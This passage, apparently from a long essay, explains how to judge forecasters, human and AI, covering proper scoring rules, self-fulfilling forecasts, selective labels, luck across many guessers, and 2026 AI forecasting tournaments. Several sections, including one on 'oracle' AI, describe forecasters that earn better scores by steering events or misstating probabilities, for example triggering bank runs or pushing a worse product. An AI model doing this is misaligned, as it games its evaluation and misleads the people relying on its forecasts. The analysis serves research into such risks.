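| There is a 30% chance that they will approve one by the end of 2040 | No | No |

Once a prediction has a date, the outcome can prove it right or wrong, unless the prediction gives a probability strictly between 0 and 1, like the 90% for the plywood duty. A long run of results can still make probabilities very hard to believe. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of twenty unrelated events and none of them happens, the chance of that result, if her probabilities were right, is about one in 29 billion, which is still not zero. A tester therefore has to decide beforehand how improbable a record must be before he rejects the forecaster. Theorems show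 that someone who knows nothing can pass many such tests.

### Untestable in principle, or only in time

A prediction that has no deadline, or whose words could mean almost anything, is untestable in principle unless it is reworded. Other predictions are well worded but can't be tested in time to inform the decisions that depend on them. A statistician in 2150 could easily check a forecast that the world's population will be below five billion on 1 January of that year, but the people who must decide now how to plan for it will all be dead.

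Human extinction is a special case because people can record that a forecast of it was wrong, but never that it was right. A forecast that no human being will be alive in 2100 has a clear meaning and a date, but if it comes true, nobody will be left to record the result.

Forecasts of human extinction can be scored only if people survive, which distorts any comparison between forecasters. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by 2100 a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%. If they are ever scored, extinction hasn't happened, so the outcome is 0 and their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.000001. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster will always win, even if 10% was the right probability.

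### Rewriting a vague prediction

The workshop owner's question about plywood was easy to make precise, because a duty is either in force on a given day or it isn't. "AI will transform medicine" needs more work. Imagine a country where two doctors read every breast-screening scan and the health service publishes yearly figures on how they were read. Someone who wanted a question with a definite answer would have to choose:

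1. **A measure:** the share of scans on which an AI system replaces one of the two doctors.
2. **A threshold:** at least half.
3. **A date:** scans from the calendar year 2031.
4. **A source:** the first published edition of the health service's screening report for that year.

The question is now whether that report shows that an AI system replaced one of the two doctors on at least half of the scans in 2031. The writer still needs rules for a few awkward cases. He has to decide whether the software has replaced a second doctor if she looks only at the scans it marks as suspicious, and how to settle the question if the health service stops publishing the figures. Which rules he picks matters less than picking them before anyone knows the result.

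A threshold too close to the current value can also make the question too easy. If software already replaced a doctor on 48% of scans and the share was rising every year, almost anyone could predict the answer, so a correct forecast would be weak evidence of the forecaster's skill.

The new question can be scored, but it covers only a small part of the old sentence's subject. It leaves out drug design, surgery, paperwork, and patients who ask a chatbot before they see a doctor. Its answer could also overstate or understate AI's effect on medicine. Software might read most of the scans while patients fared no better, or a cautious regulator might keep the software out of screening while researchers used AI to find cures for several diseases.

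A rough calculation shows how much has been lost. Suppose the screening question has a 70% chance of resolving yes in a future where AI transforms medicine, and a 30% chance in one where it doesn't. A yes then has a likelihood ratio of 70/30, or about 2.3, which would raise a 50% estimate of the transformation to 70%. Even this update assumes that people in 2031 could agree on whether AI had transformed medicine.

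### Several narrow questions around a large one

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. The questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve rigorously, while questions that resolve quickly are of debatable relevance. They acknowledge the objection that early forecasting tournaments, in which people competed to give accurate probabilities for near-future events, asked trivial questions.

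Part of their answer is to ask several short-run questions that bear on the same large one. In their example, rapid advances in AI cause major dislocation in white-collar employment by about 2040. In 2015, experts nominated three early warning signs of this scenario. They had to look for signs that correlated strongly with the long-run outcome but weakly with one another, so that each would add new information.

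The claim that AI will transform medicine could also be tested with a set of questions ranging from a low threshold to a high one. The lowest might be whether AI has replaced a doctor in any national screening programme by 2031. If the answer is no, it will be hard to maintain that AI is transforming medicine quickly. The highest might be whether AI systems made most of the country's first diagnoses in 2040 with no doctor reviewing them. If the answer is yes, it will be hard to describe the change as anything less than a transformation. The answers to the questions in between would show roughly how much medicine had changed, without anyone having to define "transform".

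The set's value as evidence depends on how independent its questions are. If three of them were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 70/30, three yes answers would have a combined ratio of about 12.7 and raise a 50% belief to 93%. If all three reflected only how much money hospitals had to spend on software, three yes answers might provide no more evidence than one, and the belief should rise only to 70%.

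Nobody can measure in advance how closely early signs are linked to a long-run outcome. Karger and colleagues say that the simplest clusters of questions rest on informed observers' hunches about these links, and those hunches are themselves predictions about 2040. Someone who gets the early questions right has therefore shown skill on those questions, but it would take separate evidence to show that the skill extends to 2040.

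## What if the prediction changes what happens?

Jonah walked into Nineveh, an Assyrian city, and announced that it would fall in forty days. The people repented, and God spared the city. Jonah therefore failed the outcome test in Deuteronomy 18, even though in the story God had sent him with that message.

Jonah was furious and told God that he had expected this. He had tried to run away by sea because he knew that God relents (Jonah 4:2). So he announced the city's destruction while half expecting that the announcement itself would prevent it.

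In Jeremiah 18:7–10, God states a general rule that he will relent if a nation he has threatened gives up its evil ways. In his essay for The Rabbi Sacks Legacy, Sacks concludes that a prophet describes a disaster in order to prevent it, so a warning that comes true has failed. Maimonides, whom Sacks quotes, gave three reasons for not counting it against a prophet when a predicted disaster doesn't happen: the people may have repented, God may be patient, or God may have postponed the disaster, as he did for King Hezekiah.

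Under that exception, nobody can refute a source that issues only warnings, because its supporters can credit repentance or mercy whenever a predicted disaster doesn't happen.

Maimonides was right that a warning that doesn't come true does not disprove a prophet, but it should still count a little against him. Suppose again that Hananiah had a 5% chance of dying within the year regardless of Jeremiah's prediction that he would. If God calls off half of the punishments that true prophets warn of, Hananiah's death has a likelihood ratio of 50/5, or 10, and raises a 10% belief that Jeremiah is a true prophet to about 53%. His survival has a ratio of 50/95 and lowers that belief to about 6%. Survival would be no evidence against Jeremiah only if true prophets' warnings came true no more often than anyone else's, in which case Hananiah's death would be no evidence for him.

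A tester can also check whether anybody heeded the warning. Jonah could explain Nineveh's survival by pointing to its public fast. If a city ignores a prophet's warning and survives anyway, his defenders have to appeal to God's patience, which nobody can observe.

### When publishing a forecast changes the odds

Forecasts can prevent what they predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads officials to impose social distancing, which then keeps cases down. Other forecasts help bring about what they predict.

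Let *p* be the probability that a forecaster publishes, and let *f*(*p*) be the chance of the event once people have reacted to the forecast. A forecast is self-consistent when *p* = *f*(*p*), meaning the published probability is still correct after people react. The table gives three made-up examples.

| Event | Chance after publishing *p* | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 | Self-consistent forecast |
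|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run on a bank | 0.1 + 0.8*p* | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Traffic jam | 0.6 − 0.5*p* | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| Flood that officials can avert | 0.9 if *p* is at most 0.5, otherwise 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | None |

A bank might have a 10% chance of a run if nobody publishes a forecast. But savers who read a worrying forecast withdraw their money, so publishing a forecast of 50% could raise the chance to 50%. If a forecaster published that forecast for 100 such banks, about 50 would have runs and an auditor would find the forecasts perfectly calibrated, even though they had caused about 40 of those runs.

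Drivers avoid a road when they hear that it will jam, so the forecast makes a jam less likely. A forecast of 60% cuts the chance of a jam to 30%, while a forecast of 40% keeps just enough drivers away that the chance is 40%.

In the flood example, officials close a barrier only when the forecast is above 50%. The chance of a flood is 10% with the barrier closed and 90% with it open, so no published forecast can be right. Boeken et al. call this the prophet's dilemma.

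In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reactions like these made economic forecasting impossible. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts how Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, answered him in 1954. They showed that a self-consistent forecast always exists if *f* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the chance jump. If someone draws *f* inside a square, from the left side to the right, without lifting the pencil, the line has to touch the diagonal, where *p* = *f*(*p*). In the flood example, the line jumps across the diagonal at 50%.

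Machine-learning researchers call such forecasts performative predictions. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt founded the field in 2020 by asking what happens when a company keeps retraining a model on outcomes that the model has influenced. Suppose the company first publishes a 10% chance of a run for banks like the one above. It sees runs at 18% of them and publishes 18%, then sees runs at 24.4% and publishes that. Its forecasts keep rising towards 50%, and each change looks like the correction of an error.

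The company could detect its forecast's influence on the risk. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that when the response is linear, as it is here, two rounds of retraining reveal how strong the influence is. The forecast rose by 8 points and then by 6.4, so the strength of the influence is 6.4/8, or 0.8. The part of the risk that does not depend on the forecast is 0.18 − 0.8 × 0.1, which is the original 10%. This calculation requires accurate frequencies from many similar banks, and Hardt shows that it becomes unreliable if savers' reactions change between rounds.

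Even the flood forecaster can appear calibrated if it chooses its forecasts at random. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that this kind of calibration is always achievable, however people respond. The forecaster could publish 50% half the time and 50.1% the other half. Floods would follow nine in ten of the 50% forecasts and one in ten of the 50.1% forecasts, but anyone who rounded to whole percentages would see only forecasts of 50%, with floods following about half of them. Perdomo's guarantee covers tests that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike, and he stresses that forecasts can pass all such tests while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

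### Scoring well by steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a forecaster can score well either by learning how the world works or by steering it towards outcomes that are easier to predict. A tester who looks only at the scores can't tell which happened.

In the bank example, a forecaster can get a much better Brier score by steering the outcome than by forecasting honestly. The expected score of a published forecast *p* is 0.1 + 0.6*p* − 0.6*p*². At the self-consistent forecast of 50%, this is 0.25, the worst possible expected score. A forecaster that announces a run as certain makes it 90% likely and has an expected score of 0.1. One that rules out a run leaves the chance at 10% and has the same expected score, so a forecaster concerned only with its Brier score has no reason to prefer that the bank survive.

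Every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem, not just the Brier score. Under such a rule, a forecaster without influence expects its best score only by reporting what it believes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for each of these rules, there are situations where a forecaster with influence does better by publishing something other than a self-consistent forecast, even when exactly one exists. In the paper's simulations with a simplified forecaster, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

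Oesterheld and his co-authors also describe a bank with three self-consistent forecasts for a run: 10%, 60% and 90%. A forecaster that always published 10% for such banks and one that always published 90% would both be perfectly calibrated and have an expected Brier score of 0.09, but runs would occur at nine times as many banks with the second. They had in mind "oracle" AI, a proposed design in which an AI system only answers questions, in the hope that this is safer. If developers trained such a system to get good scores, it might learn to influence events through its answers.

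This is unlikely to affect the workshop owner's plywood forecast, because one small order will not influence a government. But if most importers asked the same chatbot, saw its 90% forecast and rushed to order, ministers might respond by bringing the duty forward.

### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

Sometimes acting on a prediction removes the outcome that would have tested it. If a bank's model gives an applicant a 60% chance of default and the bank turns him down, the bank can't find out whether he would have defaulted. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, where a "label" is the recorded outcome for a case. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) credits the term to Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017).

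Suppose the bank has 1,000 applicants. Its model gives 800 of them a 5% chance of default and the other 200 a 60% chance, and the bank lends only to the 800. If 40 of them default, the model looks perfectly calibrated. It would look just as good if the true risk among the other 200 were also 5%, but then the bank would have turned away about 190 people who would have repaid.

Bail decisions hide the outcome in a more misleading way because defendants whom a judge keeps in jail before trial always appear in court, as *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out. A careless tester would therefore mark every prediction that such a defendant would abscond as wrong, much as the plain outcome test marks Jonah's prophecy wrong. A more careful tester would leave those defendants out, but would then be testing only on people whom a judge was willing to release. *Learning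 under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes the same point about training. A model trained on those cases predicts how a defendant will behave if a human has already judged him a good risk, which is narrower than what people ask it to predict.

Lenders often estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved, a practice called reject inference. But every method of filling in missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify, according to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*.

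Differences between decision-makers provide firmer evidence, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses them to set bounds on outcomes that nobody observed. For example, a court might assign 100 defendants at random to each of two judges. The stricter judge releases 60, and 6 of them fail to appear. Any number of the 40 she detained might also have failed to appear, so the total if she had released everyone lies between 6 and 46. The more lenient judge releases 90, and 18 of them fail to appear, so the total for his defendants lies between 18 and 28. Because the court assigned the cases at random, his narrower range should also apply to her defendants, apart from chance variation. The method provides no information about defendants whom every judge detains, some of whom may not be eligible for bail.

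### A forecast for each course of action

A forecaster can avoid the prophet's dilemma by publishing a conditional forecast, which gives a separate probability for each action people might take. The flood forecaster can say that the chance of a flood is 90% if the barrier stays open and 10% if officials close it. Both numbers stay right whatever the officials decide. Jeremiah 18 in effect turns Jonah's message into a similar conditional forecast, that the city will fall unless it repents. Boeken and his co-authors prove that a correct conditional forecast exists as long as the forecast affects the event only through the action it is conditional on. A bank forecast that is conditional on a government rescue would not meet this requirement if the published number also made savers panic.

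However, the tester sees the outcome of only one option, so a forecaster can lie about the others without being found out. Boeken and his co-authors adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm to show why it might. Suppose a company can launch one of two products. The first has a 50% chance of success, the second has a 25% chance, and the company will launch whichever one gets the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the company launches the first product and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25. If it claims that the first product has only a 20% chance, the company launches the second, worse product, and the forecaster's expected score improves to about 0.19.

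The company could instead pay the forecaster according to the product's success, which removes the reason to promote the worse one. But the forecaster could then earn the full reward with inaccurate numbers, as long as they ranked the products correctly. In 2011, Chen and colleagues proposed another remedy, which is to take every option at least occasionally and weight each score by one over the chance of taking that option. If the company launches the less promising product one time in ten, that product's score counts ten times. Lying about the first product would then worsen the forecaster's expected score by 0.09. The drawback is that the company must sometimes launch a product it expects to fail.

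### Sealed forecasts

A tester can keep a forecast from influencing anyone by sealing it until the question resolves. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which can't affect events, from public ones, which can. A sealed forecast for the bank should be 10%, and a forecaster that wrote 50% would soon have a poor record.

The drawback of sealing a forecast is that nobody can use it. If Jonah had sealed his prophecy, Nineveh would presumably have fallen and he would have been proved right. Officials could not ethically seal a flood warning to test its accuracy.

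A good sealed record shows that the forecaster can predict what happens when nobody hears its forecasts, but users usually want to know what will happen after they hear them. A sealed forecast of a 90% chance of the flood would be correct, but if the forecaster published it, officials would close the barrier and the chance would fall to 10%.

Very short horizons can achieve part of what sealing does. Boeken and his co-authors cite a 2021 study that forecast Covid-19 only over periods too short for new health measures to have much effect. This allowed the forecasts to be public but limited how far ahead the study could predict.

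### Randomly withheld advice

An evaluator can test forecasts while people use them by withholding some at random. A hospital could record a model's forecast for every patient but show doctors the forecasts for only a random half. Outcomes among the other patients would test the forecasts almost as if doctors had seen none of them, and comparing the two groups would show how seeing the forecasts changed outcomes.

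Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a harsher version to find out whether predictions affect outcomes at all. The tester assigns yes-or-no predictions at random, ignoring the facts of each case, and compares what happens to the two groups. If the event occurs at rates *a* and *b*, they estimate that each group needs at least

*N* = 3.84 × [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²] / [2(*a* − *b*)²]

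cases for the difference to show up at the usual 5% significance level. The same arithmetic works for comparing patients whose doctors saw a forecast with patients whose doctors didn't. If the advice moves the rate from 50% to 55%, the hospital needs about 770 patients in each group, and if it moves the rate by only one point, it needs about 19,000. Even then, a real difference would reach significance only about half the time, so a cautious tester would want more.

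Some patients in the withheld group may come to harm that a warning would have prevented. For loans and bail, the tester has to go further and ignore the model's advice in some cases, because the missing outcomes can't be observed any other way. If the bank lends to 20 of its 200 rejected applicants and the model was right about them, it should expect 12 defaults. A court that did the same would release people it had reason to think dangerous.

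A tester cannot withhold a recession forecast from half of an economy. The tester could instead publish some forecasts and seal others at random, but each recession would then count as one case, and the formula requires hundreds.

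## How long a track record separates skill from luck?

After the plywood duty came into force, the workshop owner's belief that the chatbot had skill rose from 10% to about 17%. A likelihood ratio of 100 would have raised it to about 92%. She could reach that level by asking about many more events that resolve soon and that the chatbot's answers won't influence. The number she needs depends mostly on how much better the chatbot is than the rival she compares it with. She also has to know how she came to see this record, because in a large crowd of guessers, someone can get a perfect record by luck.

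### Why honesty gets the best score

A record is easier to interpret if the forecaster had no reason to misstate its beliefs. Suppose it believes that an event has probability *q* but states *p*. Its expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*

= (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the term before it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. The forecaster therefore gets its lowest expected score only by stating exactly what it believes, which makes the Brier score strictly proper.

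Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. Suppose a tester uses the distance between forecast and outcome, where lower is better, instead of its square. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely then expects a score of 0.42 if she says so and 0.30 if she claims to be certain it will happen. Under the Brier score, the same two answers have expected scores of 0.21 and 0.30, so exaggerating makes her expected score worse.

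This argument assumes that a forecaster wants to maximize her expected score. In a tournament with hundreds of entrants, the winner has probably been lucky as well as skilled, so a forecaster who cares only about winning may do better by giving forecasts more extreme than her beliefs, even if the scoring rule is proper.

### Counting the questions

When questions are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose the chatbot assigns 90% to events that have a 90% chance, while its rival always assigns 50%. Each event that happens multiplies the ratio by 1.8, and each one that doesn't multiplies it by 0.2. On average, a question adds 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.368, to the natural logarithm of the ratio. Since ln 100 is about 4.605, the ratio takes about 13 questions to reach 100. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

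| True chance, which the forecaster states | Rival's forecast | Questions for an expected ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 13 |
| 90% | 80% | 126 |
| 60% | 50% | 229 |
| 55% | 50% | 920 |

A vendor that compares its system with coin-flipping has chosen the easiest baseline to beat. The same excellent forecaster needs nearly ten times as many questions to show that it beats a baseline that assigns 80% to every event because such events usually happen.

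These figures are also only averages (strictly, averages of the logarithm). A forecaster whose 90% forecasts each have exactly a 90% chance of being right has a 62% chance of missing at most once in 13 questions, and the ratio would then be above 200. Two misses would leave it at about 26, and more would lower it further. So there is a 38% chance that 13 questions would not convince her.

When both forecasters are competent and their probabilities vary from question to question, testers usually compare Brier scores. They take the difference between the two scores on each question and ask whether its average is far enough from zero. The number of questions they need is about

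*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*²

where *d* is the true average difference and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting errors in both directions, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it detects a real difference four times in five. If *d* is 0.02 and *s* is 0.2, the answer is 784 questions. A standard deviation of 0.2 is about what results when two forecasters differ by 20 percentage points on events with roughly even odds.

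A difference of 0.02 is realistic. It is slightly smaller than the lead that the Claude models tested by Li and colleagues had over the overall frequency. Detecting half that difference would take four times as many questions. With only 50 questions, a tester could reliably detect only differences of about 0.08 or more. A person who made one prediction a week would need 15 years to make 784. An AI system can answer that many questions in a day, but the tester still has to wait for them to resolve.

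### Questions with a shared cause

Suppose the workshop owner asks separately about new duties on plywood, steel screws, varnish and hinges. If a single decision by one minister will settle all four, four correct answers are little more evidence of skill than one. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent questions by dividing the actual number by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the size of each related group and *r* is the correlation of the score differences within it. If the 784 questions came in groups of eight with a correlation of 0.5, they would provide only as much evidence as about 174 independent ones.

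Some researchers choose or count their questions with this in mind. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026), a live test of AI forecasting, allows at most one question per real-world event. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) reports that its 4,974 questions cover 4,119 separate events or data series.

Other shared causes are harder to spot in a list of questions. Metaculus, a forecasting site that runs tournaments for AI systems, tells its own bots that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". That is sound advice in most years, but a bot that follows it would do well on a hundred seemingly unrelated questions in a quiet season and get many of them wrong together in a turbulent one. A record from one season is therefore weaker evidence than its number of questions suggests.

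### The best of a thousand guessers

If 1,024 people each guess ten even-odds events, on average one of them will get all ten right. A classic stock-tip fraud exploits this. The fraudster writes to 1,024 investors, telling half of them that a share will rise this week and the other half that it will fall. The next week he writes only to the 512 who received the correct prediction, and splits them the same way. After ten weeks of this, one investor has received ten correct predictions in a row. He offers to sell her the eleventh, and from the predictions she has received, she can't distinguish him from a tipster who is never wrong.

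A company can do much the same without meaning to. If its engineers try 8 models with 16 prompts and 8 ways of combining the answers, they have tested 1,024 forecasters. Even if none has any skill, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets all ten questions right, assuming they guess independently. The company can then publicize the winner without mentioning the other 1,023. A perfect ten from a forecaster named beforehand is 1,024 times as likely with perfect foresight as with guessing, but if the company would have published whichever record was best, this likelihood ratio falls to about 1.6. Variants of one system tend to make similar guesses, so the real chance would be below 63% and the real ratio above 1.6, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

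Profits from betting raise the same difficulty. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a developer behind Preseen, an AI forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. He multiplied his stake by about 55,000, and if Kalshi's prices were fair, his chance of doing that was at most 1 in 55,000. That would be overwhelming evidence of skill if he had been chosen in advance, but people heard about him because of his return. If a million gamblers each staked $35 at fair odds and kept betting until they had $1.94 million or nothing, about 18 would succeed. Few Kalshi customers are likely to have bet that recklessly, so he probably had some skill, but a full list of his bets would be much better evidence than his total return.

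### Keeping the whole record

The investor would have recognized the fraud at once if she could have read all the letters. Registering every forecast in advance makes the same check possible for an AI forecaster. Before the first outcome, the company names the exact system, the scoring rule and the closing date, and someone else chooses the questions. The company then files every forecast with a third party and publishes them all at the end, including the bad ones.

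A company that wants to keep its forecasts private until the questions resolve can publish a cryptographic commitment. It puts the forecasts and a long random number in a file, runs the file through a hash function (a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters), and publishes the string. In practice, nobody can recover the file from the string or find a different file that produces the same string. After the questions resolve, the company releases the file, and anyone can check that it matches the string. Without the random number, a competitor could work out a forecast by trying all 101 whole-number percentages.

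A dated commitment proves that the forecasts existed before the outcomes were known, but not that they were the only ones. The fraudster could commit to 1,024 files and later open only the one that turned out well. The tester therefore needs a list of every commitment the company made, and should count any it refuses to open as failures.

Skipping questions is a milder form of selection. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, one bot had a top-five average score but had answered only 51 of 297 questions. Metaculus ranks bots by total score, partly to reduce the noise from lucky averages like this, and that bot came 41st. Metaculus also picked its best bots on one set of questions and compared them with humans on another. This is a good general remedy for selection, since the luckiest of 1,024 guessers has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of also guessing the next ten events correctly.

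Even with a complete record, a tester can mislead herself by choosing when to stop based on the results. If she runs an ordinary significance test after every question and stops at the first result that passes the 5% threshold, a forecaster with no advantage will eventually pass. With only ten evenly spaced checks, that forecaster's chance of passing rises from 5% to about 19%.

A test by betting stays valid however often she checks. She starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on each question at the rival's odds, guided by the forecaster's probabilities. If the forecaster says *p* and the rival says *r*, an event that happens multiplies her money by *p*/*r*, and one that doesn't multiplies it by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*). Her money is therefore always equal to the likelihood ratio. If the rival's probabilities are right, the average multiplier is

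*r* × *p*/*r* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*) = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

The bets are then fair, and no rule for when to stop can turn fair bets into an expected profit. If her $1 had more than a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching $100, she would have an expected profit by stopping there. So the chance is at most 1 in 100, and she can check her money every day for years without weakening the test.

She can also adapt the test to related questions and to many forecasters. If ten questions will all resolve on the same election night, she should divide her money among them, because multiplying the ten ratios together would treat the questions as independent. If she gives $1 to each of 1,024 forecasters, the best one has to reach $102,400 to give her the same protection against luck that $100 gives with a single forecaster.

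By this measure, some real results are modest. The Hindustan Times also reports that FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, had made 6% since June on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio. That is a ratio of 1.06 against the market's prices, although the gains of a cautious bettor who stakes little on each question will understate what she knows. A large gain would show only that the market's probabilities were wrong. The forecaster's could be wrong too, and someone who knows nothing can pass many tests of whether probabilities are right.

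### Where AI forecasters stand in late 2026

Live tests such as ForecastBench and Prophet Arena collect forecasts before the outcomes are known. Metaculus runs one of the most careful comparisons between bots and people. In its spring tournament, which ran from 7 January to 15 April 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots.

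On 99 questions, a team of the best bots scored −1.25 against the professionals' team, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score favours the professionals. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03 on 93 questions, with an interval from −28.63 to −11.41. They have clearly improved a lot, but may not have caught up. Metaculus warns that a score this close to zero does not establish a tie, because 99 questions are too few to rule out a real gap in either direction. Individually, nine of the ten professionals had higher total scores than every bot.

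On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open seasonal contest, for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AI models took the top two places. Jeffrey Liang, a developer in Texas, says he built the winning bot in under 150 hours.

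The result seems genuine, but the Cup is a weaker test than the one against professionals. The Hindustan Times notes that entrants in Metaculus's contests are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Entrants also earn points for how long their forecasts stay close to the answer, so a bot that constantly checks the news has an advantage apart from its judgment. Three of the top five places are harder to explain by luck than a single win, but bots that run on similar models and read the same news can all get lucky together.

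The human field is also smaller than it looks. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Cup, in the top 3%. But only 54 entrants had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 33rd among them, below the middle. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen calls such results closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head contests, though he thinks AI is now close to human performance.

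ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Half its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the other half from data series such as share prices. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For the top system, from Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time.

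The superforecasters had answered questions only once, in July 2024. The AI systems answered later questions, so the Institute has to adjust for how hard each set was, and it says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison sets improving AI systems against a two-year-old measurement of the superforecasters' performance. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but the Institute acknowledges the same weakness and plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

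Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, tested in *The Copier Line* whether anyone on ForecastBench beats the market. Forecasters can see a market price that is ten days old when their answers are due. On 11 August, 442 of 527 entries had done significantly worse than the up-to-date price, and none had done significantly better once Dominus corrected for running 527 tests. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the old price and 68.1 with it. Copying that price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

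Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Without the correction, Cassi's lead in Brier score was 0.022, with a 95% interval from 0.006 to 0.040. The superforecasters' lead was 0.017, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.035, on only 57 resolved questions. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had already singled them out. That is fair for the superforecasters, who were in the benchmark before it had any scores, but less convincing for Cassi. The Institute singled out Cassi in July because it was already at the top, and some of the questions behind that ranking were probably also in the August test.

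All these standings are for ordinary questions with fairly short horizons. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Institute tested them about a year ago.

### Losing to a simple rule

General-purpose models look much weaker than the specialised bots when testers compare them with a good baseline. On 14 September 2026, Tao and colleagues opened a batch of prediction-market questions, 144 of which resolved in time for scoring. They gave four current models the same search results and hid the market price. The models' last forecasts before each event scored between 0.217 and 0.244 (lower is better), while the market scored 0.176. The market's prices at the start of the batch, up to two weeks earlier, scored 0.215.

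Without search results, all four models scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. The questions were hard because Tao and colleagues had left out any that were nearly settled according to market odds. The models were also mostly cheaper ones in a simple set-up, so the result doesn't contradict the specialised bots' success. But the workshop owner's chatbot may well be more like these models than a tournament winner.

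Li and colleagues tested two Qwen models from 2024, also without search. The smaller model did worse than a baseline that always predicted the overall frequency. The larger one scored 0.210 against the baseline's 0.216, but about 1,500 questions were not enough to show that the difference was real.

For a quantity that changes over time, the usual baseline is its last value. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed language models the first fifth of an AI model's training run and asked them to predict the rest. They used 682 real runs and a skill score that is 0 for repeating the last value and 1 for a perfect forecast. On smooth curves, the best language model scored 0.66, hardly better than the 0.62 of a program that only fits curves. On noisy curves, the best language model scored 0.43, but most methods barely beat the last value. Forecasts of a single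 AI research agent's progress were no better than the last value.

A model can also beat a baseline easily on one task and fail on a similar one. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions with results for 269 experiments on eight tasks. Predictions from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, shared 81% of their variation with the results on one task and 2% on another. Both figures are rough because there were only about 34 experiments per task, but the gap is too large to ignore.

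A forecaster that loses to a baseline may still provide information that the baseline lacks. Suppose a market gives a 70% chance and a model gives 50% for events that really have a 65% chance. The market is much closer, but moving its forecast a quarter of the way towards the model's gives the right answer. Tiwari and colleagues found an effect of this kind with four older open models on past questions. The best model's Brier score was about 25% worse than that of the forecast already available from a market, a crowd or a statistical method. Combining the models with that forecast still improved it by 3.35% (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%).

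The benefit roughly halved when the models saw the existing forecast before answering. So if there is already a market price for the plywood duty, the workshop owner should ask the chatbot for its forecast before mentioning that price. She could then move her own estimate slightly from the market's price towards the chatbot's answer, but she would need a record of both forecasts on earlier questions to know how far.

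## Can a forecaster who knows nothing pass the test?

With a complete record and enough questions, a tester can rule out luck. But a forecaster who knows nothing useful about the events may still pass if he knows how the record will be scored, because he can choose his forecasts to suit the test. Such a forecaster is called strategic, and a test is manipulable if he can pass it with high probability however the events turn out. Since the 1990s, economists and statisticians have proved that many sensible tests are manipulable, including the usual check of calibration.

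### The game

The theorems concern a game with a fixed order of play:

1. The tester announces a test, a rule that passes or fails any combination of forecasts and outcomes.
2. The forecaster states his probabilities, either one day at a time or all at once. To state them all at once, he announces a law, which gives a probability to every possible sequence of outcomes.
3. Nature, the game theorists' word for whatever decides the outcomes, produces them.
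4. The tester applies her rule.

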